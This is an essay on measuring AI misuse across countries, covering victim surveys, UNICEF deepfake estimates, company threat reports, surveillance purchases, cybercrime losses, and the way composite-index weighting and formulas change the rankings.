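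A useful proxy for misuse rises when misuse rises and adoption stays the same. Suppose a police force owns 1,000 face-recognition cameras and uses them only to look for kidnappers. In February it starts using them to identify strikers, whom officers then visit at home. A survey of strikers could detect the change, but purchase records could not, because the force bought no new cameras. If the force had instead bought another 1,000 cameras and still used them only to look for kidnappers, total purchases would have doubled without any misuse.

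People often choose a measure because it is convenient. Revealing Reality's *DCMS Online Harm Feasibility study* (2025), written for a British ministry, assesses measures of online harm on validity and ease of use. Purchase records are easier to collect than victims' answers, which is probably one reason so many indices measure something closer to adoption than to harm.

### How crime surveys find unreported victims

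Criminologists have the same problem as the makers of a misuse index, since many victims never go to the police. The US government has therefore run a survey since the 1970s, now called the National Crime Victimization Survey. Interviewers ask a random sample of households about crimes in the previous six months, whether or not they were reported. They describe events in plain words because victims may not know that what happened to them was legally robbery. They then ask for details so that staff can classify each event and remove duplicates.

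Interviewers also ask whether the police heard about the crime, which helps estimate the share of crimes that police detect. For example, surveys of 2,000 people in each of two countries might find 40 victims of voice-cloning fraud per country, of whom 10 went to the police in the first country but only 2 in the second.

share reported in the first country = 10 ÷ 40 = 25%

share reported in the second country = 2 ÷ 40 = 5%

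Police records would show five times as much fraud per person in the first country, although 2 per cent of people were victims in both. For crimes that victims notice, a survey can therefore provide independent evidence of what share of cases is detected, which a count of reported cases cannot.

The method has its own errors. People remember old events as recent ones, so the American interviewers return to the same households every six months and check new answers against earlier ones. Small samples are a bigger problem for AI misuse, because most kinds are rare. For a simple random sample of n people, of whom a share p are victims, the 95 per cent margin of error is roughly:

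margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

In a survey of 1,000 people, a measured rate of 4 per cent has a margin of error of 1.2 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be from 2.8 to 5.2 per cent. The true rate in a neighbouring country with a measured rate of 3 per cent could be lower, higher or the same. Halving the margin takes four times as many interviews.

Careless answers can also distort estimates of how common a rare event is. Suppose 90 per cent of victims say yes, but so do 1 per cent of everyone else, perhaps because they misread the question. The survey would show a rate of 2.8 per cent in a country where the true rate is 2 per cent, and 1.4 per cent in one where it is 0.5 per cent. The first country has four times as many victims per person, but the survey would show only about twice as many.

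### Sexual deepfakes in ten countries

*Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to compare countries on one kind of AI misuse, deepfake pornography. In May and June 2023, the polling company YouGov surveyed 16,693 adults for the study, at least 1,600 in each of ten countries. The researchers described deepfake pornography to respondents as realistic fake porn made by using AI to swap actors' faces with other people's.

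Respondents first said whether, since turning 18, anyone had created, shared or threatened to share intimate images of them without consent. Those who mentioned digitally altered images then said whether these included a video and, if so, whether the video was a deepfake. A woman whose colleague had used AI to make a fake nude photograph of her would not have counted, because the deepfake question covered only videos.

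Overall, 2.2 per cent of respondents reported being victims (95 per cent interval 1.8 to 2.6). The rates were highest in Australia (3.7 per cent), South Korea (3.1) and Mexico (2.9), though with samples of this size, the order of those three could easily be due to chance. Belgium had the lowest rates for each kind of abuse.

South Korea and at least parts of Australia had laws that covered such material, which few countries in the study did, while Belgium had none. An index that counted laws would have put Belgium behind both countries. Umbach and colleagues conclude that the laws are not enough to deter people. That may be right, but the rates might have been even higher without the laws, and some offenders may have lived abroad.

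Victims may also be more likely to recognise a deepfake in countries where more people have heard of deepfakes. About 33 per cent of Australians knew at least a little about deepfake pornography, compared with 19 per cent of Poles. But the figure for Belgium was 32 per cent, so awareness can't easily explain the gap between Belgium and Australia. The Netherlands had the highest awareness, at 39 per cent, but wasn't among the three countries with the most victims.

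The researchers also asked people what they had done themselves, and 1.8 per cent admitted to making, sharing or threatening to share such material. The United States had the highest rate, at 2.6 per cent, and Belgium the lowest, at 0.3 per cent. Admissions have the advantage of coming from the offender's country, where a misuse index should count the case, whereas victims' answers measure exposure. But offenders lie, and the wording of the question also matters. In one part of the survey, 1.0 per cent of respondents said they had made deepfake pornography. In another, which asked only people who already knew something about it, 0.6 per cent of the whole sample said they had made it of an ordinary person.

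The rate of abuse reported in victim surveys rises when a larger share of AI users commit abuse, but also when more people use AI and the same share of them commit it. A rate per inhabitant therefore shows how common the abuse is, but not how likely an AI user is to commit it.

### The UNICEF surveys of children

Larger surveys now cover children. UNICEF runs the Disrupting Harm project with INTERPOL and ECPAT International, a network that campaigns against the sexual exploitation of children. According to UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (February 2026), at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their images manipulated into sexually explicit deepfakes within a year. In some of the countries, this happened to 1 child in 25.

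The statement says that 1.2 million children "disclosed" this, but the number is an estimate from a much smaller sample. Interviewers visited households and surveyed about 1,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17 in each country, along with 1,000 parents or carers. UNICEF then scaled up the national rates, in effect like this:

victims = share of surveyed children × population aged 12 to 17 × share online

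If a country had 10 million children of the surveyed age, with 80 per cent of them online, and 2 per cent of those surveyed were victims, the estimate would be 160,000 victims. If all the children then got internet access and the rate stayed at 2 per cent, the estimate would rise to 200,000. The total therefore depends partly on internet adoption, though the rate need not. UNICEF also warns, in *1 in 5 children across 21 countries have experienced tech-facilitated sexual exploitation*, that its results represent only children who use the internet, a limitation that matters more where fewer people are online. A child who never goes online can still be a victim, because a classmate needs only a photograph to make a sexual deepfake.

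The newest figure is slightly lower. *Through Children's Eyes* (2026), from UNICEF's research office, Innocenti, reports that people used AI to create sexual images or videos of over 1.1 million children in one year. The lower figure doesn't indicate improvement, because it covers nine countries (Armenia, Brazil, Colombia, the Dominican Republic, Mexico, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Pakistan and Serbia) instead of 11. The interviews ended in early 2025, so neither figure includes anything made with the better image generators released since.

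The report shows that the police hear about few of the cases a survey can find. It covers all sexual abuse through digital technology in 21 countries. Victims reported less than 1 per cent of cases to the police, a social worker or a helpline, and told nobody about more than 4 in 10.

When so few victims come forward, a rise in reports is hard to interpret. Report Remove helps children in the United Kingdom get sexual images of themselves taken off the internet. In the first half of 2026, it received 420 reports of images that children believed were faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). More children may be victims, or more of them may have heard of the service. Some of the images may also have been made with ordinary editing software. Global Issues' *Deepfake Abuse Is Abuse* (2026) puts cases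 of AI-facilitated child abuse in the United States at 4,700 in 2023 and over 67,000 in 2024. Much of that increase may be real, but a count of known cases also grows when companies search harder or start labelling cases as AI.

The UNICEF project also asked children about their own use of AI, which an index needs to know to separate misuse from adoption. UNICEF Innocenti's *Snapshot of AI Usage and Concerns Among Children and Parents* (2026) reports that the share of children who had ever used AI ranged from 18 to 50 per cent across ten countries. Suppose that 2 per cent of children were deepfake victims in both the country with the lowest share and the one with the highest. The first would have about 11 victims for every 100 child users of AI, and the second would have 4. But child users are a
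 poor denominator, because the offenders may be adults or live abroad, and only 30 per cent of the children who used AI had used it to make or edit images or videos. A better one would be the number of people of any age in the country who use AI to make images.

### Victims and people who know victims

Two surveys have produced the figure "one in 25" for AI and the sexual abuse of young people, but they measured different things. Kate Chaney's *AI now used in one in four cases* (2026), a summary on an Australian politician's website, reports that at least one in 25 of the 1,894 Australians aged 16 to 18 surveyed in early 2026 had experienced online sexual victimisation involving AI before turning 18 or had a close friend who had. UNICEF's figure covers only children who were themselves victims within a single year, and applies only to the worst-affected countries.

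The difference is large. If each young Australian has five close friends, knows what happened to them, and all six have the same independent risk p, then:

1 − (1 − p)⁶ = 4%, so p ≈ 0.7%

Under these assumptions, the rate of direct victimisation would be about one in 150. The calculation is crude, because offenders often target several girls at one school, but it shows why an index can't put the two figures in the same column. The full study, *AI and non-AI facilitated online child sexual victimisation* (Cubitt et al., 2026), covers abuse with and without AI, so it could show whether AI is adding to the total or replacing other ways of making the same images.

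The World Economic Forum's fraud figure has the same weakness. Computing's *Cyber fraud and geopolitics reshaping global threat landscape, warns WEF* reports that nearly three-quarters of respondents to the Forum's survey said cyber-enabled fraud had personally affected them or someone they knew in 2025. If each respondent knew the experiences of 50 other people, an individual risk of about 2.6 per cent would produce that result. A country where people have more friends, or talk more openly about being cheated, would look more dangerous even if the individual risk were the same.

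### Harms that victims don't notice

A young woman in Montenegro told UNICEF's interviewers that she opened a message from a fake Instagram profile and found a picture of her head on someone else's body. If the sender had kept the picture or shared it only in a private group, she would never have known about it and would have answered no to a survey asking whether anyone had made such a picture of her. She also couldn't easily tell whether it was made with AI or an ordinary photo editor.

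Digitally altered images were the least common experience that respondents reported in Umbach, Henry and Beard's ten-country survey of 2023. But in a later paper, *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025), they also point out that victims may not know that someone has made or shared images of them.

Surveillance is usually even harder to notice. Someone who walks past a police camera can't tell whether software compared his face with a watchlist, and most people would never learn that an agency used AI to search their messages. A welfare applicant may know that the office refused her claim but not that an algorithm flagged her. Propaganda spread by a network of bots has no particular victim.

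Fraud victims usually notice that their money is gone, but may not know how the fraudster worked. A man who gets a phone call in his daughter's voice may suspect a clone once he reaches his real daughter, but if he gets a well-written email, he cannot tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. A survey should therefore ask victims what happened, with questions such as "Did someone imitate the voice of a person you know?", and let researchers judge whether AI was used.

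Victims may also be afraid to answer. Women asked about sexual images may deny being victims if a relative is in the room, and few people in a dictatorship would tell a stranger that the police had questioned them about a protest. A low rate from a survey inside Turkmenistan would therefore be poor evidence that its police rarely misuse AI. For crimes by private offenders, an index team can reduce the problem with private or online questionnaires. For crimes by the state, surveys of exiles may be safer, though exiles aren't a random sample of the country's population.

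### What AI companies can see

The companies that run AI models observe misuse directly, because abusers have to send them requests. Several publish threat reports on accounts they have banned, and these reports can reveal where an operation came from. OpenAI described ten cases in its June 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, and judged that four probably originated in China. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude in attacks on about thirty organisations.

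Threat reports name the offender's country more often than victim surveys can, and they would rise if customers began to abuse the same accounts more. They are still a poor basis for comparing countries. The number of cases a company finds in a country is roughly:

cases found = misuses × share on the company's service × probability of detection

Suppose a country has 100 gangs that misuse AI. Eighty use one company's AI service, and the company catches half of them, so it finds 40. Sixty of the 80 then switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The company now finds 10 gangs, and its report shows a fall of three-quarters although all 100 are still active. If the company then hired more investigators and caught all 20 gangs still using its service, misuse would seem to have doubled.

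The Paris Peace Forum's *Bridging the Evidence Gap on AI Misuse in Cyberspace* (July 2026), whose contributors include AI companies, security firms and INTERPOL, warns that such a shift is under way. Once developers release the weights of open-weight models, they can see almost nothing of how they are used. Some criminals also buy access to commercial models from brokers who pool fraudulently created accounts. The AI company may then see a broker's account in one country when the user lives in another.

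Counts of banned accounts are a worse measure of misuse than case reports. A broker with 500 accounts adds 500 bans to the count, while a careful intelligence agency may add only one. Companies also have different rules, so one may ban a user for a request that another would just refuse.

Dividing by the number of users doesn't solve the problem. Anthropic's threat reports include Chinese operations, but its usage figures leave China out, so misuse per user can't be calculated for China from its data. Politics may also distort the reports, since an American company has less reason to publicise misuse by its own government, which may be a customer, than by China's.

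According to the Paris Peace Forum, an AI developer can see what attackers try to make a model do, but often not whether they broke into anything. Firms that monitor networks see the malicious traffic, and firms that protect individual computers see which files the attacker touched, but neither can usually tell whether the attacker used AI. There is no shared standard for marking an incident as AI-related, so these records would be difficult to combine even if the developers and firms all agreed to share them.

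### The effect of AI on an attack

The Forum argues that, for most purposes, people should now assume that attackers use AI and ask how much capability it adds and what damage follows. INTERPOL similarly says in the paper that AI is often only one part of a criminal scheme, so the police need to know how it changed the nature, scale and impact of the crime.

Simple counts of AI use will become less informative. Suppose a gang sends 10,000 fraudulent emails a month and cheats 50 people. With AI it writes better emails and cheats 200, so AI's effect is 150 extra victims a month. Once every gang uses AI, the share using it can't rise any further, but the number of extra victims can still grow if the emails get more convincing.

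One of the paper's headline figures partly measures AI adoption by criminals rather than additional harm. Security companies recorded about 89 per cent more AI-enabled operations by attackers in 2025 than in 2024, across more than 250 groups that they track. The figure would have risen even if those groups had carried out the same attacks on the same victims and only started using chatbots to write their code. Every such use is misuse under a strict definition, but it may not have harmed anyone who would otherwise have been safe.

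Other figures measure effects more directly but don't show whether AI caused them. In the fastest intrusions that one company studied, the median time from first break-in to data theft fell to 72 minutes, about a quarter of the previous year's. AI is a plausible cause, and *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the agency also blames AI for faster attacks. But better tools without AI, or more stolen passwords for sale, could have the same effect. Neither the 89 per cent nor the 72 minutes is specific to one country.

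The Forum's argument is less convincing for governments. It is rarely safe to assume that a particular police force scanned a particular march, so whether it used AI still matters. The use itself may also be a breach, even if the police identified nobody. An index could reasonably measure the effects of AI use by criminals while counting the uses by states.

The Paris Peace Forum plans to collect this evidence in an annual AI-Cyber Threat Index. Its planned sources include patterns of abuse seen by model developers, prices on criminal markets, and records of attacks on hospitals, charities and local governments. The Forum said it would unveil the first edition at its meeting on 10 and 11 November 2026, but it is unclear whether the index has been published. The July paper describes an index that would assess misuse in cyberspace as a whole instead of ranking countries, which is sensible because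 it is hard to determine where an attacker is located.

### Purchases that follow protests

Contracts for surveillance technology mostly measure adoption, and a government that hides its purchases appears to have bought nothing. But the dates of contracts can help show why a government bought the technology. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) combined Chinese government contracts for face-recognition AI with records of local unrest since the early 2010s. It found that unrest in an area led the local government to buy more of the technology, and that these purchases reduced later unrest.

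Chinese police bought more face recognition after protests, which suggests that political control was part of the purpose, since police who wanted only to catch thieves would have little reason to buy more then. A list of contracts alone would not show this. The timing doesn't establish how the police used the systems afterwards, and a force that buys cameras after a riot may want to identify people who set fire to shops. Fewer later protests are worrying evidence of a chilling effect, but the authorities may also have arrested organisers or met some of the protesters' demands. The researchers tried to deal with this by using the weather, which affects whether people protest but is outside any government's control.

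An index could borrow the idea by measuring how purchases respond to protest instead of how large they are:

response = average purchases after unrest − average purchases at other times

Suppose country A spends $100 million on face recognition every quarter, with or without protests. Country B normally spends $20 million, but spends $60 million in the quarter after a large protest. A has adopted far more, but its response to protests is zero, while B's is $40 million. Because this indicator subtracts each country's normal spending, it depends much less on adoption than total spending does.

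The calculation could still miss the worst offenders. A government that already has cameras on every corner needs no new ones after a protest, so its response might be zero. The calculation also requires dated contracts, which many governments don't publish, and a country with constant protests would have no protest-free quarters for comparison. The result is best treated as a reason to investigate B's police, not as a count of their misuses.

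*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by the same economists, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import surveillance AI from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. It found no similar pattern in imports of AI from the United States. This again gives some indication of the buyers' motives, but exports alone are not evidence of misuse by the seller.

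### Losses from cybercrime

One way to measure harm is to add up the money victims lose. People and companies reported about $16.6 billion of losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2024. Reported losses rise when fraudsters cheat more people with the same tools, so they pass the first test for a proxy. But they also depend on who complains and how much there is to steal. Data breaches cost an average of about $4.4 million worldwide in 2025 and over $10 million in the United States, according to IBM figures cited by the Forum. The American average may be higher because companies there have larger databases and more expensive lawyers, not necessarily because they suffer worse attacks.

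Losses are also recorded in the victim's country. If a gang in Ghana robs pensioners in Canada, the loss is counted in Canada, so a ranking by losses would largely reflect which countries have rich targets. The World Cybercrime Index is better for locating offenders, because its experts named the countries where offenders live.

Isolating AI's share is harder still. The Forum notes that most published estimates don't separate it from other cybercrime costs. In principle:

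AI's share = actual losses − losses without AI

Suppose a gang stole $10 million last year without AI and $15 million this year with it. If nothing else changed, AI's share is $5 million. If the gang also doubled its staff, AI's share may be close to zero. If banks had learned to block the gang's old methods, and it would have gone out of business without AI, AI's share is all $15 million. A publisher who counts every loss in which AI played some part as an "AI loss" would report $15 million in all three cases.

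Researchers could narrow the range by comparing similar crimes. If losses to telephone fraud rose sharply among speakers of languages that voice-cloning software handles well, but stayed flat among speakers of languages it handles badly, AI would be a likely cause. The comparison could still mislead, because software companies tend to support the languages of rich countries first, and rich countries attract fraudsters anyway. Until such studies exist, a misuse index should publish cybercrime losses as background and leave them out of the AI score.

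| Source | Harms covered | Rises with misuse if adoption is fixed? | Main bias | Dependence on adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim surveys | Sexual deepfakes, fraud, threats | Yes, if victims notice | Unnoticed harm; fear or shame | Moderate, unless the survey also measures AI use |
| Reports to police and helplines | The same, where victims come forward | Yes | Willingness to report and knowledge of the service | Moderate |
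| Company threat reports and bans | Misuse of the company's own models | Yes, if the company detects it | Company effort; no view of open-weight models | High, since they cover only the company's users |
| Purchases and exports | None directly | No | Secret contracts | Almost total |
| Purchases after unrest | Possible political surveillance | Only if misuse requires new equipment | Governments that already own enough | Lower than for total purchases |
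| Cybercrime losses | Fraud, extortion, data theft | Yes, but so do losses without AI | Wealth of the victims | Unclear, because nobody can isolate AI's share |

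## Combining indicators into one score

Victim surveys, case counts and expert ratings come in different units. To produce one score per country, a team has to put them on a common scale, decide how much weight to give each, and choose a formula to combine them. Any of these choices can change the country rankings. So can the choice of what to divide the misuse by, which teams make earlier and often without much thought.

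### Misuse per resident, per user and per deployment

Suppose a country has 10 million residents, one million of whom use AI. Its public bodies run 200 AI systems, and there are 20 misuses a year. The government then buys another 200 systems to translate forms and plan bin collections, and another million people start asking chatbots for recipes.

| | Before | Harmless adoption doubles | Adoption and misuse both double |
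|---|---|---|---|
| Misuses | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Per million residents | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Per million AI users | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Per 100 deployments | 10 | 5 | 10 |

If adoption doubles and all the new use is harmless, the rates per user and per deployment halve, even though the same 20 misuses occur. A government could therefore improve its published rate by buying harmless tools such as translation software. If misuse doubles along with adoption, those two rates stay the same. Only the rate per resident rises, but, as with the deepfake surveys, it can't show whether people are behaving worse or AI is just more widely used.

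The rate per resident best shows how much misuse people live with. The rate per individual search is better for judging how officials behave, because it keeps translation software out of the denominator. A police force could still lower that rate by running thousands of harmless searches, so the team should also publish the number of misuses. A rate per user suits crimes such as voice cloning, because the offenders are ordinary users.

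### Putting indicators on a common scale

The usual method is min-max rescaling, which the European Commission's *10 step pocket guide to composite indicators and scoreboards* describes as subtracting the minimum and dividing by the range. For misuse, where less is better, the team has to turn the scale around:

score = 100 × (worst country − this country) ÷ (worst country − best country)

One country with an extreme value can push all the other countries' scores close together. The pocket guide suggests treating outliers when the data are very lopsided, for example by giving the extreme country the next-highest value. Another option is to rescale the logarithms of the values. The table applies all three methods to five imaginary countries.

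| Misuses per million residents | Min-max | Min-max with the outlier reduced to 8 | Min-max on logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 98 | 67 | 82 |
| 6 | 96 | 33 | 72 |
| 8 | 94 | 0 | 65 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Plain min-max scaling gives a country with 8 misuses almost the same score as one with 2. Reducing the outlier separates those two but gives the country with 100 misuses the same score as the country with 8, which is a bad result for an index meant to find the worst offenders. Logarithms avoid both problems. The handbook from the European Commission and the OECD describes a UN technology index that uses them for telephones and electricity, because extra telephones matter less once a country has plenty. That reasoning is harder to defend for misuse, since a rise from 50 misuses to 100 would lower a country's score by the same amount as a rise from 1 to 2.

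A country's min-max score also depends on what other countries do. If the worst country in the table cut its misuses from 100 to 50, the plain score of the country with 8 would fall from 94 to 87.5, even though its own count had not changed. Keeping the endpoints fixed from year to year prevents this. The Global Index on Responsible AI uses fixed endpoints for its policy indicators but not for most of the statistics it takes from other sources.

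### Weights without a theory

The OECD calls weights "essentially value judgements", whichever method produces them. Most index makers give every indicator the same weight, which the OECD warns can disguise the lack of any basis for choosing. Equal weights can also turn out unequal once a team sorts its indicators into groups, as AGILE's treatment of incidents showed. The Global Index on Responsible AI has five equally weighted dimensions, and background conditions make up 30 per cent of each. One dimension has two such conditions and another has five, so:

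share of electricity from low-carbon sources = 1/5 × 0.3 × 1/2 = 3.0%

data protection and privacy = 1/5 × 0.3 × 1/5 = 1.2%

Low-carbon electricity counts two and a half times as much as data protection in an index of responsible AI. Adeleke and colleagues report that leaving out the electricity indicator changes countries' ranks more than leaving out any other indicator.

Some teams ask experts to divide 100 points between the indicators. This makes someone responsible for the weights, but the result depends on which experts take part. Another method, called "benefit of the doubt", gives each country the weights that produce its best score. When the OECD tried this on the technology index, Finland, the United States and Sweden tied for first place. In a misuse index, a government that spies on protesters could be scored almost entirely on how well it fights fraud.

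Ravallion (2011), in *Mashup Indices of Development*, argues that many composite indices have no theory to guide their weights. Market prices give statisticians a defensible way to add haircuts to cars when they calculate GDP. He calls an index a "mashup" if only the available data limit its makers' choice of indicators and weights. The weights still determine how much of one indicator makes up for a loss in another, but usually nobody checks these trade-offs. He calculated that the UN's Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy, implicitly valued an extra year of life at about 50 cents in Zimbabwe and almost $9,000 in the richest countries.

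Members of the Human Development Index team replied that the index isn't a complete measure of welfare, so its trade-offs don't represent values. Ravallion answers that the index implies those values whether or not anyone intended them, and that users may act on them without noticing. I think a misuse index would have the same problem. Suppose it gives equal weight to surveillance and fraud, each scored from 0 to 100. If a country loses all 100 surveillance points for 50 wrongful police searches per million residents, and all 100 fraud points for 1,000 fraud victims per million, one wrongful search counts as much as 20 fraud victims. The misuse index's team may be willing to defend that ratio, but it should publish it.

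Surveys could help to set each indicator's weight. One method in the OECD's handbook is to have people choose between imaginary scenarios and infer the weights from their choices. But people in different countries may well want different weights, and a single ranking can use only one set.

### Why a weight is not the same as influence

Even a weight that everyone accepts may not have the effect they expect. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, imagine a dean who scores her staff on publications, teaching and administration, and averages the three. The scores are equally spread out. Teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, but publications are unrelated to either. The influence of each indicator is its squared correlation with the total:

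influence of publications = 1 ÷ (3 + 2 × 0.7) ≈ 23%

influence of teaching, and of administration = (1 + 0.7)² ÷ (3 + 2 × 0.7) ≈ 66%

The figures add up to more than 100 per cent because teaching and administration overlap. Teaching has almost three times the influence of publications, even though the two have the same weight.

The same problem could arise in an index that gives equal weight to misuse, AI laws and AI strategies, with misuse in the place of publications. Countries that pass AI laws probably tend to publish strategies as well. If the correlations were the same as in the dean's example, the index would mostly rank countries by their AI laws and strategies, even though misuse had a third of the weight.

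Paruolo and colleagues found gaps between indicators' declared weights and their actual influence in real indices. The four indicators in the 2009 Human Development Index had weights from 11 to 33 per cent but roughly equal influence. In a university ranking, the ratio of teachers to students had a weight of 20 per cent but only 9 per cent of the total influence. Changing the weights often can't close these gaps. In four of the five indices for which they tried to calculate better weights, giving every indicator its declared influence would have required negative weights for some indicators.

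An indicator with little influence in this sense can still be morally important. If 130 of 135 governments never used AI weapons against their own people, an indicator of such attacks might have little influence on the overall ranking, but it should greatly affect the scores of the other five. A publisher should therefore print each indicator's influence beside its weight and explain any large difference, without assuming the two must match.

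### Two countries and four formulas

Compensability means that a formula lets a good result on one indicator cancel a bad result on another. For example, a hypothetical country P has excellent AI laws, but its police use AI to hunt dissidents. It scores 95 for policy and 15 for conduct, where a higher conduct score means less misuse. Country Q scores 50 for both.

| Formula | P | Q | Ranked first |
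|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 55 | 50 | P |
| Geometric mean (square root of the product) | 38 | 50 | Q |
| Minimum | 15 | 50 | Q |
| Threshold: arithmetic mean, but at most 40 if conduct is below 20 | 40 | 50 | Q |

The arithmetic mean is fully compensatory, meaning that each extra point for policy makes up for a point lost on conduct. P's laws therefore put it ahead of Q. The geometric mean allows only partial compensation. P would need a policy score of 50² ÷ 15 ≈ 167 to match Q, but the scale stops at 100. The minimum allows no compensation, because only the lower of the two scores counts.

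The geometric mean and the minimum are poorly suited to a misuse index because they lower a country's score for any imbalance, even a harmless one. Country R, for example, has almost no AI laws and no misuse, so it scores 10 for policy and 100 for conduct. Its geometric mean is 32 and its minimum is 10, and both formulas rank it below P, whose police hunt dissidents. The threshold applies only to conduct, so with that method R keeps its average of 55 and comes first.

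The OECD points out that the geometric mean rewards countries for working on their weakest indicator, which is often desirable. But it gives a country with one very low score little credit for improving anything else. After the Human Development Index switched to a geometric mean in 2010, Zimbabwe's income was so low that, by Ravallion's calculation, it would have needed a life expectancy of over 150 years to catch up with the next-lowest country. Similarly, if a country with a policy score of 1 raised its conduct score from 50 to 100, its geometric mean would rise only from 7 to 10. With a policy score of 81, the same improvement would raise it from 64 to 90.

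Small errors near a threshold have large effects on the total. If P's conduct score were 19, its total would be 40, but with a conduct score of 21, its total would be 58. A sliding limit would avoid this jump. For example, the team could cap the total at 20 points above the conduct score, which would give P a total of 35 and leave Q and R unchanged.

### What the 2026 audit tested

An audit of the Global Index on Responsible AI shows how much such choices matter. Adeleke and colleagues describe how independent auditors recalculated the ranking in 47 ways. Forty-two of these came from combining seven methods of rescaling, three sets of weights and two kinds of average. The other five compared countries by rank or in pairs.

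Geometric averages changed the ranking most, especially with equal weights, even after the auditors softened the effect of zeros. Many countries have zeros on some indicators, and a single zero makes an ordinary geometric mean zero. The auditors therefore added 50 to each score before taking the geometric mean and subtracted 50 afterwards. Country P would get 47 by this method instead of 38.

China ranks 42nd of 135 countries, with a reported interval from 40th to 72nd. The versions of the index used to produce that interval differ only in rescaling and weights, and rescaling made little difference. So the much lower ranks probably come from versions that give the work of civil-society groups far more than its usual 10 per cent of the total weight.

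These intervals understate the uncertainty about the formula. They cover only the 15 versions with arithmetic averages and linear rescaling, which excludes all the geometric versions, and they leave out each country's highest and lowest rank. Adeleke and colleagues explain that this makes the intervals easier to interpret and keeps them consistent with their chosen method. But readers who want to know whether China's rank depends on the formula need to see the versions that change the ranking most. Even among the linear versions, about a third of countries moved by more than ten places.

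More importantly for a misuse index, the intervals reflect uncertainty about modelling choices but not about undetected misuse. Every version of the score uses the same recorded cases, so all have the same gaps. Turkmenistan, in 127th place, has an interval from 124th to 128th, much narrower than Brazil's (8th to 20th), although outsiders surely know less about what Turkmenistan's government does with AI than about what Brazil's does. China already has the maximum penalty for misuse, so discovering more misuse there couldn't lower its score, though discoveries in other countries could change its rank.

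The OECD recommends recalculating an index with different formulas and with the data varied within their likely errors. A team building a misuse index would recalculate the ranking with different detection rates and with expert ratings varied within their uncertainty. The results might be too imprecise for a league table. Høyland, Moene and Willumsen, cited by Ravallion, estimated this kind of uncertainty for the World Bank's Doing Business index of regulation. Saudi Arabia ranked 23rd, but their 95 per cent interval ran from 12th to 63rd. They recommend sorting countries into a few groups instead of ranking them individually.

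High correlations between versions of one index are no more reassuring than those between different indices. Ravallion gives the example of the World Bank, which allocates cheap loans to poor countries using an index that gives extra weight to governance. The index had a correlation of 0.96 with an equally weighted version, but he estimates that the extra weight changed the allocations of 31 of 77 countries by at least 20 per cent.

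An audit of one index also does not test the choice of what to measure. *Report ranks nation second after US* (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, 2026) reports that the centre, which is at Fudan University, released an index of AI governance in July that put China second in the world, far outside the interval from 40th to 72nd. The two indices may cover different countries, but they also define good governance differently, and recalculating either one would not reveal that difference.

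### Other indices as ingredients

Index makers often save time by reusing existing scores. The Global Index on Responsible AI takes two indicators from V-Dem and one from the Worldwide Governance Indicators, and also uses data from the World Justice Project and the Global Peace Index. These scores are a reasonable way to describe the conditions for good AI governance, but they are dangerous in a misuse index.

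If a democracy rating makes up 30 per cent of a misuse score, two countries where researchers find exactly the same AI misuse can get different totals. With ratings of 90 and 20, their totals would differ by 0.3 × 70 = 21 points. The less democratic government may well be hiding more misuse, but the difference in scores would be based on that assumption rather than on a measurement. Estimating detection from press freedom would create the same problem.

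Imported scores can also count the same evidence twice. The Worldwide Governance Indicators already combine dozens of sources, so a team that adds other well-known ratings may be counting some of the same opinions again. The World Bank's statistical model gives more weight to sources that agree with one another, and Ravallion questions its assumption that their errors are unrelated. If two sources share an error, the model will give both too much weight, and any index that uses the result will contain the same error.

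The problem gets worse when mashups contain other mashups. *Newsweek*'s 2010 ranking of the world's best countries included the Doing Business index, an environmental index and Freedom House's ratings. Ravallion's own country, Australia, came fourth, and he wrote that he had "little idea what that means".

A misuse index should therefore keep ratings of democracy and governance out of its formula. Researchers can still compare them with the finished scores.

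### Separate profiles or a single score

The simplest design is to publish three separate results for each country, on adoption, safeguards and misuse, so that P's laws can't cancel out its conduct. R would appear as a country with few safeguards and little misuse, and P as one with many safeguards and a lot of misuse. Nobody would have to decide how many laws make up for the persecution of a dissident. The team would still need a formula to combine the indicators within the misuse result, and it shouldn't let a low rate of fraud cancel out the persecution of critics.

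Some publishers already publish component scores alongside the overall score. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies, gives Meta a D+ overall and the Chinese company Z.ai a D−. On current harms, Meta gets a D− and Z.ai a C−, so a reader who saw only the overall grades could wrongly conclude that Meta does better on harm.

The case for a single score is that people pay attention to it. Alkire explains in *Measures of Human Development* that institutions create international indices to attract policymakers' attention, expose poor performance and encourage change. A minister may ignore three columns of figures but will probably notice a fall of 20 places in a ranking. Mazziotta (2024), of the Italian Institute of Statistics, adds that the human eye can't see more than three dimensions, so statisticians have to reduce a long list of indicators. That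 is a good reason not to publish 40 separate figures, but the proposed profile has only three.

The argument that a single score attracts attention is stronger, but that score doesn't have to combine misuse, adoption and safeguards. Ravallion thinks that simple measures of one well-defined thing, such as infant mortality, may have done more than mashup indices to help countries learn from each other. The publisher could put the misuse result in the headline, with its uncertainty range, and show the adoption and safeguards results beside it.

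Journalists might still average the three columns themselves. The publisher can't prevent this, but it could offer a website where readers choose their own weights and see how the ranking changes, as the OECD does with its Better Life Index. P's government would probably choose weights that rank P first, but anyone could look up how little weight it had given to misuse.

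## Testing whether a score follows misuse or adoption

A publisher who puts a misuse result in the headline has to show that it measures misuse, because critics may say that it mostly shows which countries use a lot of AI. The best answer is to run tests that the index could fail. The publisher should announce these tests before calculating any scores.

### Two constructs and two methods

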